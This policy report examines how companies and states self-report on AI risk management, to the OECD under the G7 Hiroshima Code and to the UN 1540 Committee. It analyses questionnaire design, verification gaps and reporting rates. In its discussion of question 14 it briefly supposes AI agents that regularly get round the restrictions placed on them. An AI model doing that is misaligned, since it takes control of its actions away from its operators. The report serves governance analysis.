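# Self-reporting by states and companies to international bodies on AI risk management

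## What is self-reporting to an international body, and which channels matter for AI?

A self-report is an account that a state or company writes of its own conduct and sends to an outside body. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles required members of the new International Labour Organization to report each year on how they were carrying out the labour conventions they had joined. The drafters of human rights, environmental and arms control treaties later adopted self-reporting too. Harrould-Kolieb, Van Asselt and colleagues (2023) describe regular reporting and review as "a backbone of international governance", but add that researchers still know little about how it produces the results governments expect.

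Two channels are most directly relevant to AI. Companies can report to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on how they manage the risks of advanced AI systems, answering questions based on a code of conduct that the G7 governments issued in 2023. States can report to a UN Security Council committee on what they do to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private actors, which the Council ordered them to do in 2004. The Council of Europe, UNESCO and the EU's AI Office also collect reports on AI under their own rules.

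### Reporting, implementing, complying and verifying

Filing a report is different from doing what the report describes. Implementation means taking measures to carry out a rule, such as passing a law, training customs officers or writing a company policy. Compliance means doing what the rule or commitment requires. Noncompliance means failing to do it, which is different from failing to report on it. Verification means checking a reported claim against evidence that the reporter does not control.

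Suppose a government writes to the UN that it will license exports of certain laboratory equipment. That letter is a report. The government begins to implement its commitment when its parliament passes a licensing law. Whether it complies depends on what happens at the border, because the Security Council requires states to have "appropriate effective" laws and to enforce them. Verification begins only when someone outside the government checks the claim against other evidence, such as another country's customs records.

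Any of these can happen without the others. The UN 1540 Committee's *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* says that states need not have all their legislation in place before they report, so a report submitted on time may describe laws that do not yet exist. States can also comply without effort. *Information and International Agreements* (Koremenos and Raustiala, 2010), a draft study of nearly 200 treaties, points out that governments often negotiate "shallow" agreements that commit them to what they would have done anyway. A truthful report of full compliance with such an agreement is poor evidence that the agreement changed anything.

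It is sometimes hard to say what would count as a breach. Asada (2021) argues that because the Security Council set no deadline for the duties in its 2004 resolution, technically no state would be in breach of them however long it delayed. That reasoning fits the duties to legislate better than it fits the resolution's ban on supporting would-be proliferators, which a state could violate at any time. The G7's code is even looser. Its drafters qualified many of its actions with phrases such as "where appropriate" and "where technically feasible", so a company that does not watermark its output can reply that watermarking was not feasible. Even a reader who believed that company's whole report could be unable to tell whether the company had kept to the code.

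### What a reporting channel can be for

Learning is the most modest purpose of self-reporting. Staff who must answer a questionnaire have to find out what their own organisation does, and outsiders can copy what works. The best evidence that this matters comes from human rights treaties, where expert committees review the reports that states send. *The Proof Is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019) notes that recent research associates reporting with improvements in rights practices, contrary to earlier claims that it was inconsequential. The paper documents four ways reporting could help even if a state admits no violation: officials absorb the norms, governments learn and build capacity, domestic groups mobilise around the process, and the law itself develops.

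A second use of self-reporting is to reassure the other parties to an agreement. Each party may want to keep the agreement but fear that others are cheating, and reports let them show that they intend to comply. Koremenos and Raustiala borrow the term "assurance provisions" for treaty clauses that rely on self-reporting alone. They acknowledge the weakness of such clauses, which is the fear that states will not report accurately on themselves. A cheat can write much the same report as an honest party, so where a party loses little by lying, its report gives readers little reason to change their minds.

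Reports can also direct help to where it is needed. A government that lacks export controls can say so and ask for lawyers, training or equipment. The chair of the Security Council's committee reported 33 such requests from 24 states in August 2025, according to UN Press' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*.

Breaches are harder to detect through self-reports, and treaty designers who want to detect them usually add another source of information. Koremenos and Raustiala classify these sources using terms from the study of the US Congress. In a "police patrol", a central authority regularly searches for violations, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does when it inspects nuclear facilities. In a "fire alarm", private parties complain, as when an investor takes a government to arbitration under an investment treaty. States may also monitor one another directly,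 using seismic sensors to detect underground nuclear tests or satellites to track whaling boats. Self-reports can still be useful in such systems because they give inspectors specific claims to check.

A template designed for one of these purposes may work badly for another. An open question about how a company evaluates risk lets the company answer at length, and other companies may learn a good deal from the answer. Someone looking for breaches would want narrower answers that a leaked document or an outside test could contradict, such as which model the company tested, when, against what threshold and with what result. A channel for assistance works best when a government admits that it has no law on biological materials, but the same admission in an enforcement channel invites blame. If one form were used for both assistance and enforcement, governments with more gaps to admit would have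 more reason to answer vaguely.

The UN Security Council's 1540 Committee has settled this conflict in favour of assistance. Its experts enter each state's measures in a standard table called a matrix, which the committee's *1540 Matrices* page describes as "not a tool for measuring compliance". An "X" in a field means that the committee found evidence of a relevant measure, but does not mean that the state has met its obligation.

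Some governments oppose giving the 1540 Committee oversight powers. At a February 2022 meeting, recorded in the UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction* (2022), one delegate insisted that the committee should not become "an invigilator, controller or judge". Russia told the Council in August 2025 that giving the committee functions of "control and oversight" was unacceptable. Others have long pressed for a stronger role. *Enhancing Implementation of U.N. Security Council Resolution 1540* (2007), from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, proposed giving the committee discretion to ask individual states tailored questions in light of all available information.

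### The Hiroshima Code of Conduct

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, began what it calls the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. On 30 October 2023 the leaders welcomed the resulting Code and, in the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), called on organisations developing advanced AI to commit to applying it. The text of the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers "voluntary guidance", for use while governments work out more lasting rules. It contains 11 actions:

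1. Identify, evaluate and mitigate risks across a system's life cycle, including through independent external testing.
2. Find and mitigate vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after deployment.
3. Report publicly on systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses.
4. Share information and report incidents among developers, governments, civil society and academia.
5. Develop, implement and disclose policies for governance and risk management.
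6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders.
7. Give users means of identifying AI-generated content, such as watermarks.
8. Prioritise research on societal, safety and security risks.
9. Prioritise systems that address problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Advance international technical standards.
11. Manage input data and protect personal data and intellectual property.

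Actions 3, 4 and 5 call for disclosure, so a company partly fulfils them by filing a detailed report. But a report only describes the testing and security work in actions 1 and 6.

The G7 governments promised in the Code to propose monitoring tools that would "help organizations stay accountable". They later turned to the OECD, which launched the HAIP framework, a questionnaire on the Code, on 7 February 2025, according to the *Reporting Framework* page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. By then the emphasis had moved towards learning. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) quotes the framework's stated goal as making risk measures transparent and comparable and spreading good practices. Its review of the first reporting cycle, which drew on the reports, 110 survey responses and interviews, found that the flexible format let very different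 organisations take part but made their answers hard to compare and left the framework's purpose and audience uncertain. A company unsure whether it is writing for customers, rivals or regulators will find it hard to judge how much to disclose. The paper recommends a clearer audience and stronger verification.

### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council adopted resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind all member states. The British diplomat Jennifer MacNaughtan, in *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, calls it the only universal and legally binding instrument of its kind. The main obligations in *Resolution 1540 (2004)* are in its first three numbered paragraphs. Paragraph 1 bars states from giving any support to non-state actors that try to make, acquire, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological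 weapons or the means of delivering them. Paragraph 2 requires states to pass and enforce laws that forbid anyone to do these things, attempt them, or assist or finance them. Paragraph 3 requires states to control the weapons and related materials within their territory by keeping account of them, guarding them, policing the border against smuggling, and licensing exports and goods in transit.

Paragraph 4 set up the 1540 Committee, on which all 15 Council members sit, and asked states for a first report within six months on the steps they had taken "or intend to take". The Council only "calls upon" states to report, whereas in paragraphs 1 to 3 it "decides" that they shall act. The UN 1540 Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting* leave the format and contents of the reports to each state. In 2022 the Council extended the committee's mandate to November 2032 and again called on states that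 had never reported to do so (UN Press, *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons*, 2022).

The resolution does not mention AI, but its terms are broad. It defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State", which covers a person acting alone as well as an armed group. Paragraph 2 requires laws against making or seeking a weapon, whatever tool the person uses, so these laws cover someone who tries to design a pathogen with a chatbot's help.

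Paragraph 3 applies less clearly. The Council limited "related materials" to materials, equipment and technology that international arrangements cover or that states place on their own control lists, so a government could bring an AI model under export control by listing it. If no list or arrangement covers the model, the controls would still apply to any listed materials and laboratory equipment that its user needs.

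The G7 governments address the same danger in the Code. Under action 1, they ask developers to attend to the ways in which AI can "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors", for developing, acquiring or using weapons. The two channels therefore cover different parts of the same risk. A company can describe how it stops its model from helping a weapon-maker, and a state can describe the laws and controls that the weapon-maker would face.

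Diplomats have begun to link AI to such weapons in the Council. The UAE Mission to the UN raised the risk that non-state actors could misuse AI to acquire or develop them, and Algeria's delegate made a similar point in August 2025. At that meeting, South Korea's delegate asked the committee to consider whether its matrix template, last revised in 2017, still suited current technology. Russia objected to "artificially introducing" subjects such as digital development and information security. Because the Council is divided, governments can choose to report on AI but have no agreed instruction to do so.

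### Who checks the reports

| | HAIP framework | Resolution 1540 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Organisations that develop, deploy or provide advanced AI | UN member states |
| To whom | OECD | 1540 Committee |
| Binding? | No; both the Code and the reporting are voluntary | The duties bind; the Council "calls upon" states to report |
| Public? | Yes; the OECD publishes reports | The committee's website has a page of national reports; matrices appear there with the state's consent |
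| Who checks | No independent verification; the OECD analyses the answers | Experts compile and compare information; the committee does not investigate |

The last row needs a caveat for the UN. The 1540 Committee's experts look beyond national reports, but mainly to other official government information, which the reporting state also produces. This can expose an inconsistency or fill a gap, but it falls short of verification, which requires evidence outside the state's control. The experts are also limited in asking questions. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* notes that they have no agreed mandate to engage with a state unprompted. Their proposals also need the committee's approval under a procedure that lets any member object, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows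 the Council's work.

With so little outside checking, the value of these reports as evidence depends on three questions. Who reports, and who never starts or later stops? What do the reports contain, and could anyone show a statement in them to be false? Has a state or company ever revealed its own breach in a self-report? The AI channels are too new to answer the last question by themselves, so most of the evidence has to come from treaties under which states have reported on themselves for decades.

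## What does a company file with the OECD, and what happens to the report?

A company reports on the Hiroshima Code by answering an online questionnaire. The OECD does not check whether the answers are true, so how much a reader can learn from them depends largely on the questions. The OECD has rewritten the questions twice since it tried out a first draft in 2024.

### From first draft to publication

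KDDI, a Japanese telecommunications company, reported in the first round in 2025. It was eligible because Japan belongs to the OECD. The version 1 rules on the OECD website also admitted organisations from countries that belong to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, or that adhere to the OECD's Recommendation on AI. The OECD at first sought reports from developers of advanced AI, but since version 2.0 it has also invited companies that build applications on AI models or use AI systems.

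Staff can circulate a Word copy of the questionnaire within the company, but they must submit the answers online. *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) describes how companies prepare those answers. A coordinator collects existing policies and public reports, and decides whether to write about one model, one service or the whole organisation. Departments draft the parts they know, meet to agree on a text and obtain approval for it. At KDDI, staff gave the questions to a generative AI model, which drafted answers from public sources within seconds. They then checked the drafts by hand, consulted colleagues and obtained executive approval.

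The shortcut was possible because the OECD tells companies, in *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework*, to leave out confidential and proprietary data. A report may therefore repeat, under new headings, what the company has already published. This repetition is convenient for readers but adds no independent support to the company's claims. Other companies had to collect new information from their own departments, according to *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025), by the same three researchers.

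Under version 1, a company had to answer every question and tick a box declaring that its answers were accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff then checked that the company was in an eligible country, had answered everything and had provided working links. The OECD reserved the right to ask for supporting information that it would not publish, but said it would "not assess or verify the substance of submissions".

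Under the blunter disclaimer now on the site, the OECD "does not review, screen, verify, or redact the content of submissions" before publishing them, and each organisation is solely responsible for accuracy. The Word copy of version 2.0 no longer ends with the declaration that the answers are true.

The OECD published KDDI's report on 18 April 2025. A company that commits to the Code and completes the questionnaire is also listed under the "HAIP brand", a web page showing the names, logos and reports of participating organisations. The OECD states that a listing is neither an endorsement of a company's practices nor a certification that it complies with the Code.

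Version 1 required a new report at least every 12 months, but the OECD now "invites" annual updates. KDDI's second report is labelled second quarter of 2026 but has a publication date of 2 October. Many other reports from the second and third quarters have the same date, so a reader cannot tell from the list when each company finished writing. Companies release new models every few months, so a difference of a few months can determine which models a report covers.

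Under the version 1 rules, the OECD may remove a company from the brand page if it does not report for more than a year. It has not removed lapsed companies from its public list of reports, which in November 2026 still included SoftBank's April 2025 report and no later one. The OECD may also delist a company that has given inaccurate information or "acted in a manner that is not in line with its submission". This is the closest the framework comes to penalising a false report. But the OECD does not look for such conduct, and its rules do not say who should look or how an outsider could complain. A journalist, regulator, court or employee would probably have to expose the problem before the OECD delisted a company.

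Readers could also have trouble seeing what a company had changed. In November 2025, Ema and colleagues complained that each update replaced the previous version. NTT, another Japanese telecommunications company, sent an update in September 2025, yet the only date on the OECD's list for its report from that year is 11 April. The list now keeps returning companies' 2025 and 2026 reports side by side, which is an improvement, but it would have been more useful if the OECD had kept the same questions. A practice that first appears in a 2026 report may be new, or the company may not have had a box to tick for it before. Ema and colleagues had suggested a field for companies to say what they had updated, but version 2.0 does not have one.

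Finally, the OECD analyses the reports together. In September 2025 Perset and Fialho Esposito published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, which draws on 20 submissions and covers themes such as risk identification, transparency and governance. The next review will use reports that the OECD received by 1 September 2026. From the reports alone, analysts can show which practices companies commonly claim but not how many companies follow them, because the answers are unchecked.

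### The 2024 pilot and version 1

The OECD wrote the first draft of the questionnaire with help from businesses, academics, civil society and research institutes, and tested it between 9 July and 6 September 2024. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations in 10 countries took part, including AI developers, start-ups, universities and AI auditing firms. The OECD collected their answers only to improve the questionnaire.

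The OECD's pilot draft, *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), printed the text of each of the Code's 11 actions above the questions about it. It mixed open questions with yes/no questions and tick lists. Under action 1, for example, a company ticked and described the kinds of test it used, then answered separate questions about its metrics, the limitations of its quantitative evaluations and when during development it ran them. Participants had to submit everything in one session and could comment after each action on how clear the questions were and how long they took.

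After the pilot, the G7 and OECD planned to compare the draft with other reporting schemes, remove duplication, build a better online form and create a brand for participants. The result was version 1, set out in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*. It contains 39 questions in seven sections:

1. How the organisation finds and assesses risks
2. How it reduces those risks and protects its systems and data
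3. What it discloses about its AI systems
4. Who oversees its AI work and how it deals with incidents
5. Labels and watermarks for AI-generated content
6. Research on safety and societal risks
7. Benefits to society, such as education and development projects

Grouping questions by theme spared companies some repetition but made it harder for readers to see how a company carries out each action in the Code. For example, Action 4, on sharing information and reporting incidents, is relevant to four of the seven sections, so readers have to combine answers from all four.

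The OECD also replaced most of the tick lists with open text with no page limit. This lets companies describe methods that do not fit a standard list and add caveats. But many questions have several parts. Question 1e covers a company's risk metrics and their caveats, who can report vulnerabilities to it, and any rewards it offers for disclosure. A company could write at length about its metrics, ignore the rewards and still pass a check that it had answered every question. The OECD removed the pilot's separate question about when companies run their evaluations.

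Reports had no page limit and varied greatly in length. An appendix by Bogen and colleagues lists reports of 10 pages from ABEJA, a Japanese AI company, 18 from Hitachi and 23 from Amazon, and Ema and colleagues mention a report of about 60 pages. Length is a poor guide to substance, because some companies copied material into their answers while others linked to it.

### What version 2.0 changed

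The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework on 28 May 2026, after a second pilot with organisations from seven countries (OECD, 2026). It wanted a simpler form that smaller companies could complete. The new template, *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, keeps the seven sections but has 31 numbered questions, most with follow-ups.

The biggest change is the return of tick boxes, usually followed by space for explanation. An analyst can now count how many companies say they use independent red teams, meaning outside testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Companies also have to respond to the same list of practices, so an empty box is easier to notice than a subject missing from 20 pages of prose. Outsiders could contradict some of the answers. For example, a company that reports independent red-teaming must also say whether a national AI safety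 institute was involved, and the institutes would know if the answer was false.

A ticked box does not show how many of a company's AI systems a measure covers, however. In question 8, on secure testing, the OECD tells companies to tick every measure that applies to "any AI technologies" they develop or deploy. A company that isolates the test environment for one product and leaves ten others exposed can truthfully tick the box. The boxes were meant to make reports easier to compare, but companies may also skip them in this question and describe their approach under "other", which makes comparison harder.

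Question 9.A lists safeguards for the lawful use of training data that a company can tick. Two of these are training that makes "a non-consumptive use of any underlying data" and cleaning data as part of a "transformative" process. AI developers use the same terms to argue that training on copyrighted works is legal. A company that ticks these boxes has therefore stated a legal position, but a reader counting ticks would record two more safeguards.

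Version 2.0 also separates three roles. Model developers build and train models, application developers build products on them, and deployers put the products to use. A company selects every role that fits, and labels show which questions the OECD recommends for each. An application developer no longer needs to explain how someone else gathered the data for a model. The drawback is that reports cover different topics, and some omissions are hard to justify. The OECD does not recommend question 3, on receiving and sharing incident reports, to deployers, although by its own definition they typically have day-to-day control of an application. In the cybersecurity questions, companies can tick a box to say that they have delegated the work by contract to a model or infrastructure provider, but the box does not identify the provider.

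Question 14 is new and concerns AI agents, systems that can plan and act with some independence. A company that develops or deploys them ticks the controls it applies, such as limits on the tools an agent may use, human approval for sensitive actions, monitoring and logs. It can also tick "Not currently implemented", one of the few places where a company can admit a gap without having to write about it. The OECD does not ask which agents the controls cover or how often they have failed, so a company whose agents regularly get round their restrictions could give the same answer as one whose agents stay within them.

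Most questions now have a field for "tools used" or "metrics used", linked to the OECD's online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. This is probably the change that most helps companies learn from each other, since they can look up a named tool and try it. It is less useful as evidence of safety, because a company can name a respected test without giving its score. Companies can also use the form to submit new tools to the catalogue, and those that sell such tools have a commercial reason to do so.

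Despite the simpler format, the OECD asks for more detail on some of the most important decisions. In question 2.A, companies must explain who has the authority to deploy a model or system, what evidence that person needs and which safeguards must be in place first. Question 1.A covers the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes "unreasonable"; a company without formal thresholds may describe its general policies instead. Version 1 had no question as direct on either topic.

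### One question in two versions

The questions about incident reports show how much a company's answer depends on the wording. In question 1d of version 1, the OECD asked whether an organization uses incident reports, "including reports shared by other organizations", "to help identify risks". The template allowed only a yes or no answer.

In their April 2025 submissions, both titled *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI and Anthropic each answered "yes" when asked whether they use incident reports, including those shared by other organizations, to help identify risks. A company could give that answer whether its staff study every report from their competitors or have looked through a public database once. OpenAI and Anthropic did not have to say which reports they used, who had sent them, what risks they had found or whether they had changed anything as a result.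 Both left the comments box at the end of the section empty.

The previous question, on how companies test their systems before release, allowed open text. In its report, OpenAI answered with several paragraphs. It said that more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, had worked on its GPT-4o model before launch, and it named two independent groups, METR and Apollo Research, that had tested its o1 model. Those groups could contradict the claim if it were false. Anthropic's report had one sentence, directing readers to a section of its online Transparency Hub.

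Anthropic's approach avoids copying, and a company can keep a web page more current than an annual report. But the company can also change the page after filing, and the OECD's check that links worked does not preserve the original text. Most of Anthropic's answers refer to the *Voluntary Commitments* part of its hub, which now describes how the company complies with SB 53, a California law signed in September 2025. Readers who follow the references today find different text from what Anthropic declared accurate in April.

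In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Microsoft also answered "yes" to question 1d, which allowed only a yes or no. In its open-text answer to the next question, it explained that specialists investigate the root cause of an incident and usually carry out a review afterwards to make its systems more robust. It gave no example of an incident that had led to a change.

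In version 2.0 the OECD split the subject of incident reports into two parts. Under question 2, a company can tick "Incident reports, including reports shared by other organizations" as one of 17 practices. Question 2.B then requires a written answer on how the company uses incident reports after deployment, including those from other organisations, "to identify emerging issues, update risks assessments, and trigger corrective action".

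Companies can no longer answer the question with just "yes", which is a clear improvement. But a company can still satisfy the form by saying that a safety team reviews reports every week and passes serious ones to management, without identifying any incident, model or date. The answer would be easier to check if the OECD also asked the company to describe one recent incident and what it changed as a result.

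### The dispute over comparable answers

The OECD wanted reports that readers could compare, but it needed companies to volunteer them. Ema and colleagues saw this difficulty when they interviewed staff from 11 of the first 19 reporting organisations in April and May 2025. Many said that some questions were unclear and that they had not known how much detail to give. Some could not tell whether the OECD wanted information about a particular model or company-wide policy. Others valued the loose definition of "advanced AI systems" because it could include small models, openly available models and agents.

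Scoring was more contentious, and some participants objected strongly when the researchers presented evaluation criteria and a sample ranking of reports at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025. Ema and colleagues concluded that simple rankings could discourage companies from taking part. They also cited Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A company could raise its score by improving its report without improving its safety work. They recommended treating the framework as "credit for transparency efforts" and leaving audits to other schemes.

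Business at OECD, a business lobby, welcomed a common format that could make companies' measures easier to compare, but stressed that companies would share information voluntarily and at their own discretion (*Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, 2025). Bogen and colleagues, who had found the first reports hard to compare, wanted more structure and stronger verification.

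Companies and researchers were not always on opposite sides. Some of the company staff whom Ema and colleagues interviewed suggested a word or page limit. Microsoft proposed separate modules for model developers, application developers and deployers, partly to make reports more comparable, and the OECD adopted much the same division in version 2.0. According to IT Brief Australia, Microsoft worked through the informal OECD-led task force that developed that version. The OECD acknowledged in *Complete the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework by 15 April 2025* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the companies that helped develop version 1. Companies know their own practices and can point out unworkable questions, but they also have an interest in avoiding embarrassing ones.

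The companies' threat to leave is credible because reporting is voluntary, and a company with a poor score could stop. But there is little evidence that a ranking would have made them leave. The interviews show only that some companies disliked being ranked. The interviewees had also written the reports that the researchers proposed to grade, and eight of the 19 organisations did not take part.

Goodhart's law is a better objection, and it applies to version 2.0 even though the OECD publishes no scores. Anyone can now count a company's ticked boxes and rank it against others. Such a ranking would favour companies that interpret the boxes generously and large companies with many products, since one product is often enough to justify a tick.

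Version 2.0 of the OECD's reporting framework does not require companies to name the model they are describing. To help readers compare developers, the OECD could require a few checkable facts about each developer's latest model, such as who tested it before release, and publish them without grades or rankings. Companies could still explain their methods in their own words.

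## How many companies report to the OECD, and what do their reports say?

By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports on the Hiroshima Code from 44 organisations. Several of the best-known American developers reported in both 2025 and 2026, and about two-thirds of the organisations that reported in 2025 have reported again. However, fewer than four in ten of the organisations that pledged in May 2026 to file a report had filed one six months later. The reports describe many safety practices but give little evidence of how well they work.

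### Counting the reports

The OECD published the first 19 reports between February and 23 April 2025. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says they came from 19 companies, although one came from Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. The twentieth report came from TELUS Digital, a Canadian outsourcing firm, on 28 May, and five more organisations followed between October and December. The OECD's list has no new reports for the next nine months. The OECD then published 31 reports on 2 October 2026 and four more in November, bringing the year's total so far to 35.

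Studies of the first round use different totals because the researchers stopped counting at different times. The OECD's September 2025 paper by Perset and Fialho Esposito, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers the 20 organisations that had reported by then. A study by Bogen and colleagues for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two Washington research organisations, covers 24. It leaves out only Infosys, an Indian IT company whose report came out on 29 December.

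The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page gives a third figure, 25, for the number of reports analysed in the September 2025 paper. The paper cannot have covered all 25, because the OECD published five of them after it came out. The correct denominator for percentages based on the paper's findings is therefore 20.

The mix of countries where reporters are based changed between 2025 and 2026. In 2025, 16 of the 25 reports came from Japan and the United States, and none came from France. In 2026, ten of the 35 reports have come from France, more than from any other country. France has the G7 presidency in 2026 and the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris, so French companies probably heard more about it than others did. No organisation based in Italy or the United Kingdom, both G7 members, is listed in either year.

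Many of the 19 organisations that reported for the first time in 2026 use AI or build products on it. They include RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport; Malt, an online marketplace for freelancers; and Jus Mundi, a legal research service. Cohere, a Canadian company, is the only well-known developer of large general-purpose models among the 19. The OECD now has the broader range of reporters it wanted, but the growth is much weaker evidence that the framework covers the companies that build the most powerful systems.

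### Who reports again, and who keeps a pledge

Nobody knows how many organisations could report. Version 2.0 is open to companies that merely use AI, and almost every large company now does. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) studied 200 of the world's largest listed companies and classified 186 as AI deployers. The share of all eligible organisations that submit reports would be close to zero and would not mean much. A submission rate is more useful when calculated among earlier reporters or organisations that have pledged to report, because both groups have shown that they know about the framework and are willing to take part.

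The rates below come from matching names across the OECD's lists, with "OpenAI" and "OpenAI Opco, LLC", for example, counted as one company.

| Group | Had filed | Divisor | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that pledged in February 2025, by the end of April 2025 | 12 | 13 | 92% |
| Organisations that reported in 2025 and filed again by 30 November 2026 | 16 | 25 | 64% |
| Organisations that pledged in May 2026, by 30 November 2026 | 21 | 56 | 38% |
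| Of those 56, organisations that had reported in 2025 | 11 | 16 | 69% |
| Of those 56, organisations that had never reported | 10 | 40 | 25% |

Text copies of the OECD's tables leave out Google's name, so we infer from the gaps that it reported in 2026 and pledged in May 2026. Without Google, the return rate would be 15 of 25 and the pledge rate 20 of 55.

The nine organisations that have not reported again are ABEJA, AI21, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital and West Lake. All their reports were more than a year old by 30 November 2026, ABEJA's by only 12 days, so all nine would have been late under version 1's 12-month rule.

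There is no obvious pattern in which organisations filed again. Two of the three smallest in the first round, MGOIT of Romania and Data Privacy and AI of Germany, did, while Amazon and SoftBank did not. TELUS Digital did not file again, but its parent company, TELUS, did, and counting that report as covering both would make the return rate slightly higher. A rate based on 25 organisations and a single interval is a weak guide to return rates in later years.

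Organisations reported faster after the first round of pledges than after the second. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names 13 companies that pledged in February 2025 to take part. The OECD had published reports from 12 of them within 11 weeks, and Amazon's followed in October. In May 2026 the OECD announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete version 2.0, and its table lists 56. Six months later, 21 of the 56 had a report on the OECD's site.

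Part of the explanation is who pledged. The 13 companies in 2025 were all large, and some had helped to write the questions. The 2026 list includes many small French technology firms, and organisations that had reported before were much more likely than newcomers to keep their pledge. Practice may make the second report easier, or the first round may have attracted companies that were always going to report. The figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

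The 35 organisations that have not yet filed have not necessarily broken their pledge, because it had no deadline. The OECD encouraged them to report by 1 September 2026 to be included in its next review, but its *Inside AI risk management*, an analysis of 23 November 2026 by three members of its staff, extends this to 15 January 2027. The share of pledging organisations that have reported could therefore rise quickly over the winter.

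Still, the pledge list was a poor forecast of who would report. It had 56 names, but only 35 organisations had reported in 2026 by 30 November, and 14 of those, including Anthropic, NTT and Hitachi, were not on the list.

### Which leading developers are missing?

The developers of well-known AI models fall into several groups:

| Developer | Reported in 2025 | Pledged in May 2026 | Reported in 2026, by 30 November |
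|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI21 | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No |
| Meta, xAI | No | No | No |

Amazon is the most surprising of these, because it helped to develop version 1, pledged to report in both years and was the slowest of the original 13 companies to file. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that informed version 1 had submitted a report, so Amazon is not unusual among the framework's designers. A company can help decide what its competitors will be asked without having to answer the questions itself.

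Mistral AI, the French developer, has given the OECD a pledge but no report, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI have given it neither. A missing report is weak evidence about a company's safety work, because the company may publish the same information elsewhere. But without a report from Meta, readers can't compare its answers with Google's on the same questions. If companies with weaker practices are less willing to report, the published reports will also make the industry look more careful than it is. Voluntary reports can't show how large this effect is.

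Chinese developers appear never to have been eligible to report. China meets none of the conditions that the OECD set for a reporter's home country in version 1 of the framework, and the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* includes the same form of test. A Chinese company's subsidiary in an eligible country, such as Singapore, could perhaps report for itself, but none has.

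So the absence of DeepSeek and Alibaba from the list is not evidence of whether they would be willing to report, but it does limit what the framework can achieve internationally. Bogen and colleagues proposed opening the framework to organisations from every country in the Hiroshima process's "Friends Group", a set of governments that support its principles. They counted 13 such countries whose organisations could not report, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. China is not one of the 13, so its companies would still be unable to report.

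### What companies said in the first round

The OECD's paper on the first 20 reports describes practices that companies had in common, without trying to verify them. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the findings, companies identified risks by combining measurements with expert judgement. Many also attacked their own systems to look for weaknesses or used AI tools to help examine them. Developers of the most capable models had also set capability thresholds, which commit a company to adding safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, for example in helping a user to carry out a cyberattack.

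Companies described several layers of protection against the risks they had found. They tested systems in secure environments and released them in stages. They filtered the training data, adjusted the model's behaviour with further training and screened its output. Common security measures included encryption, continuous monitoring and penetration testing, in which a company hires or appoints people to try to break into its systems. A few were also looking at security problems that artificial general intelligence might bring.

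Companies that sell to consumers published model cards or system cards, which describe what a system can do, how the developer tested it and where it fails. Those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. Outsiders cannot read those contracts, so such a company's OECD report may be one of the few public descriptions of how it handles risk.

The paper also found that most of the organisations told users when AI was involved, through their policies or the design of their products. Far fewer used technical tools such as watermarks or cryptographic signatures, which let someone check where an image or a text came from after it has left the product. The OECD acknowledged in a press release (2025) that these tools "remain limited beyond some large firms". The G7's Code calls for them only "where technically feasible", so companies could admit to not having them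 without admitting to a breach of the Code. Their openness on this point does not show that they would be as open about gaps that are harder to excuse.

On governance, the OECD described dedicated AI teams, specialised committees, board oversight and incident response plans. It also saw a greater willingness to share lessons from failures, though its summary gives no example of such a lesson.

The main limitation of these findings is that the summary reports them as "many", "most" or "a small number" and seldom gives counts. There was little alternative, because version 1 was mostly open text. If a company does not mention penetration testing, it may not do any, or the person who wrote the answer may not have thought of it, and a count of mentions would not distinguish between these cases.

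The OECD drew stronger conclusions than this evidence allows. It opened its press release by saying that leading developers were "taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure", but the reports show only that developers say they are doing so. It went further in the summary, describing transparency as "becoming a norm, not an exception" based on 20 organisations that had volunteered. Norms sometimes begin this way, but the later record is mixed, since more organisations reported in 2026 while a third of the first group did not.

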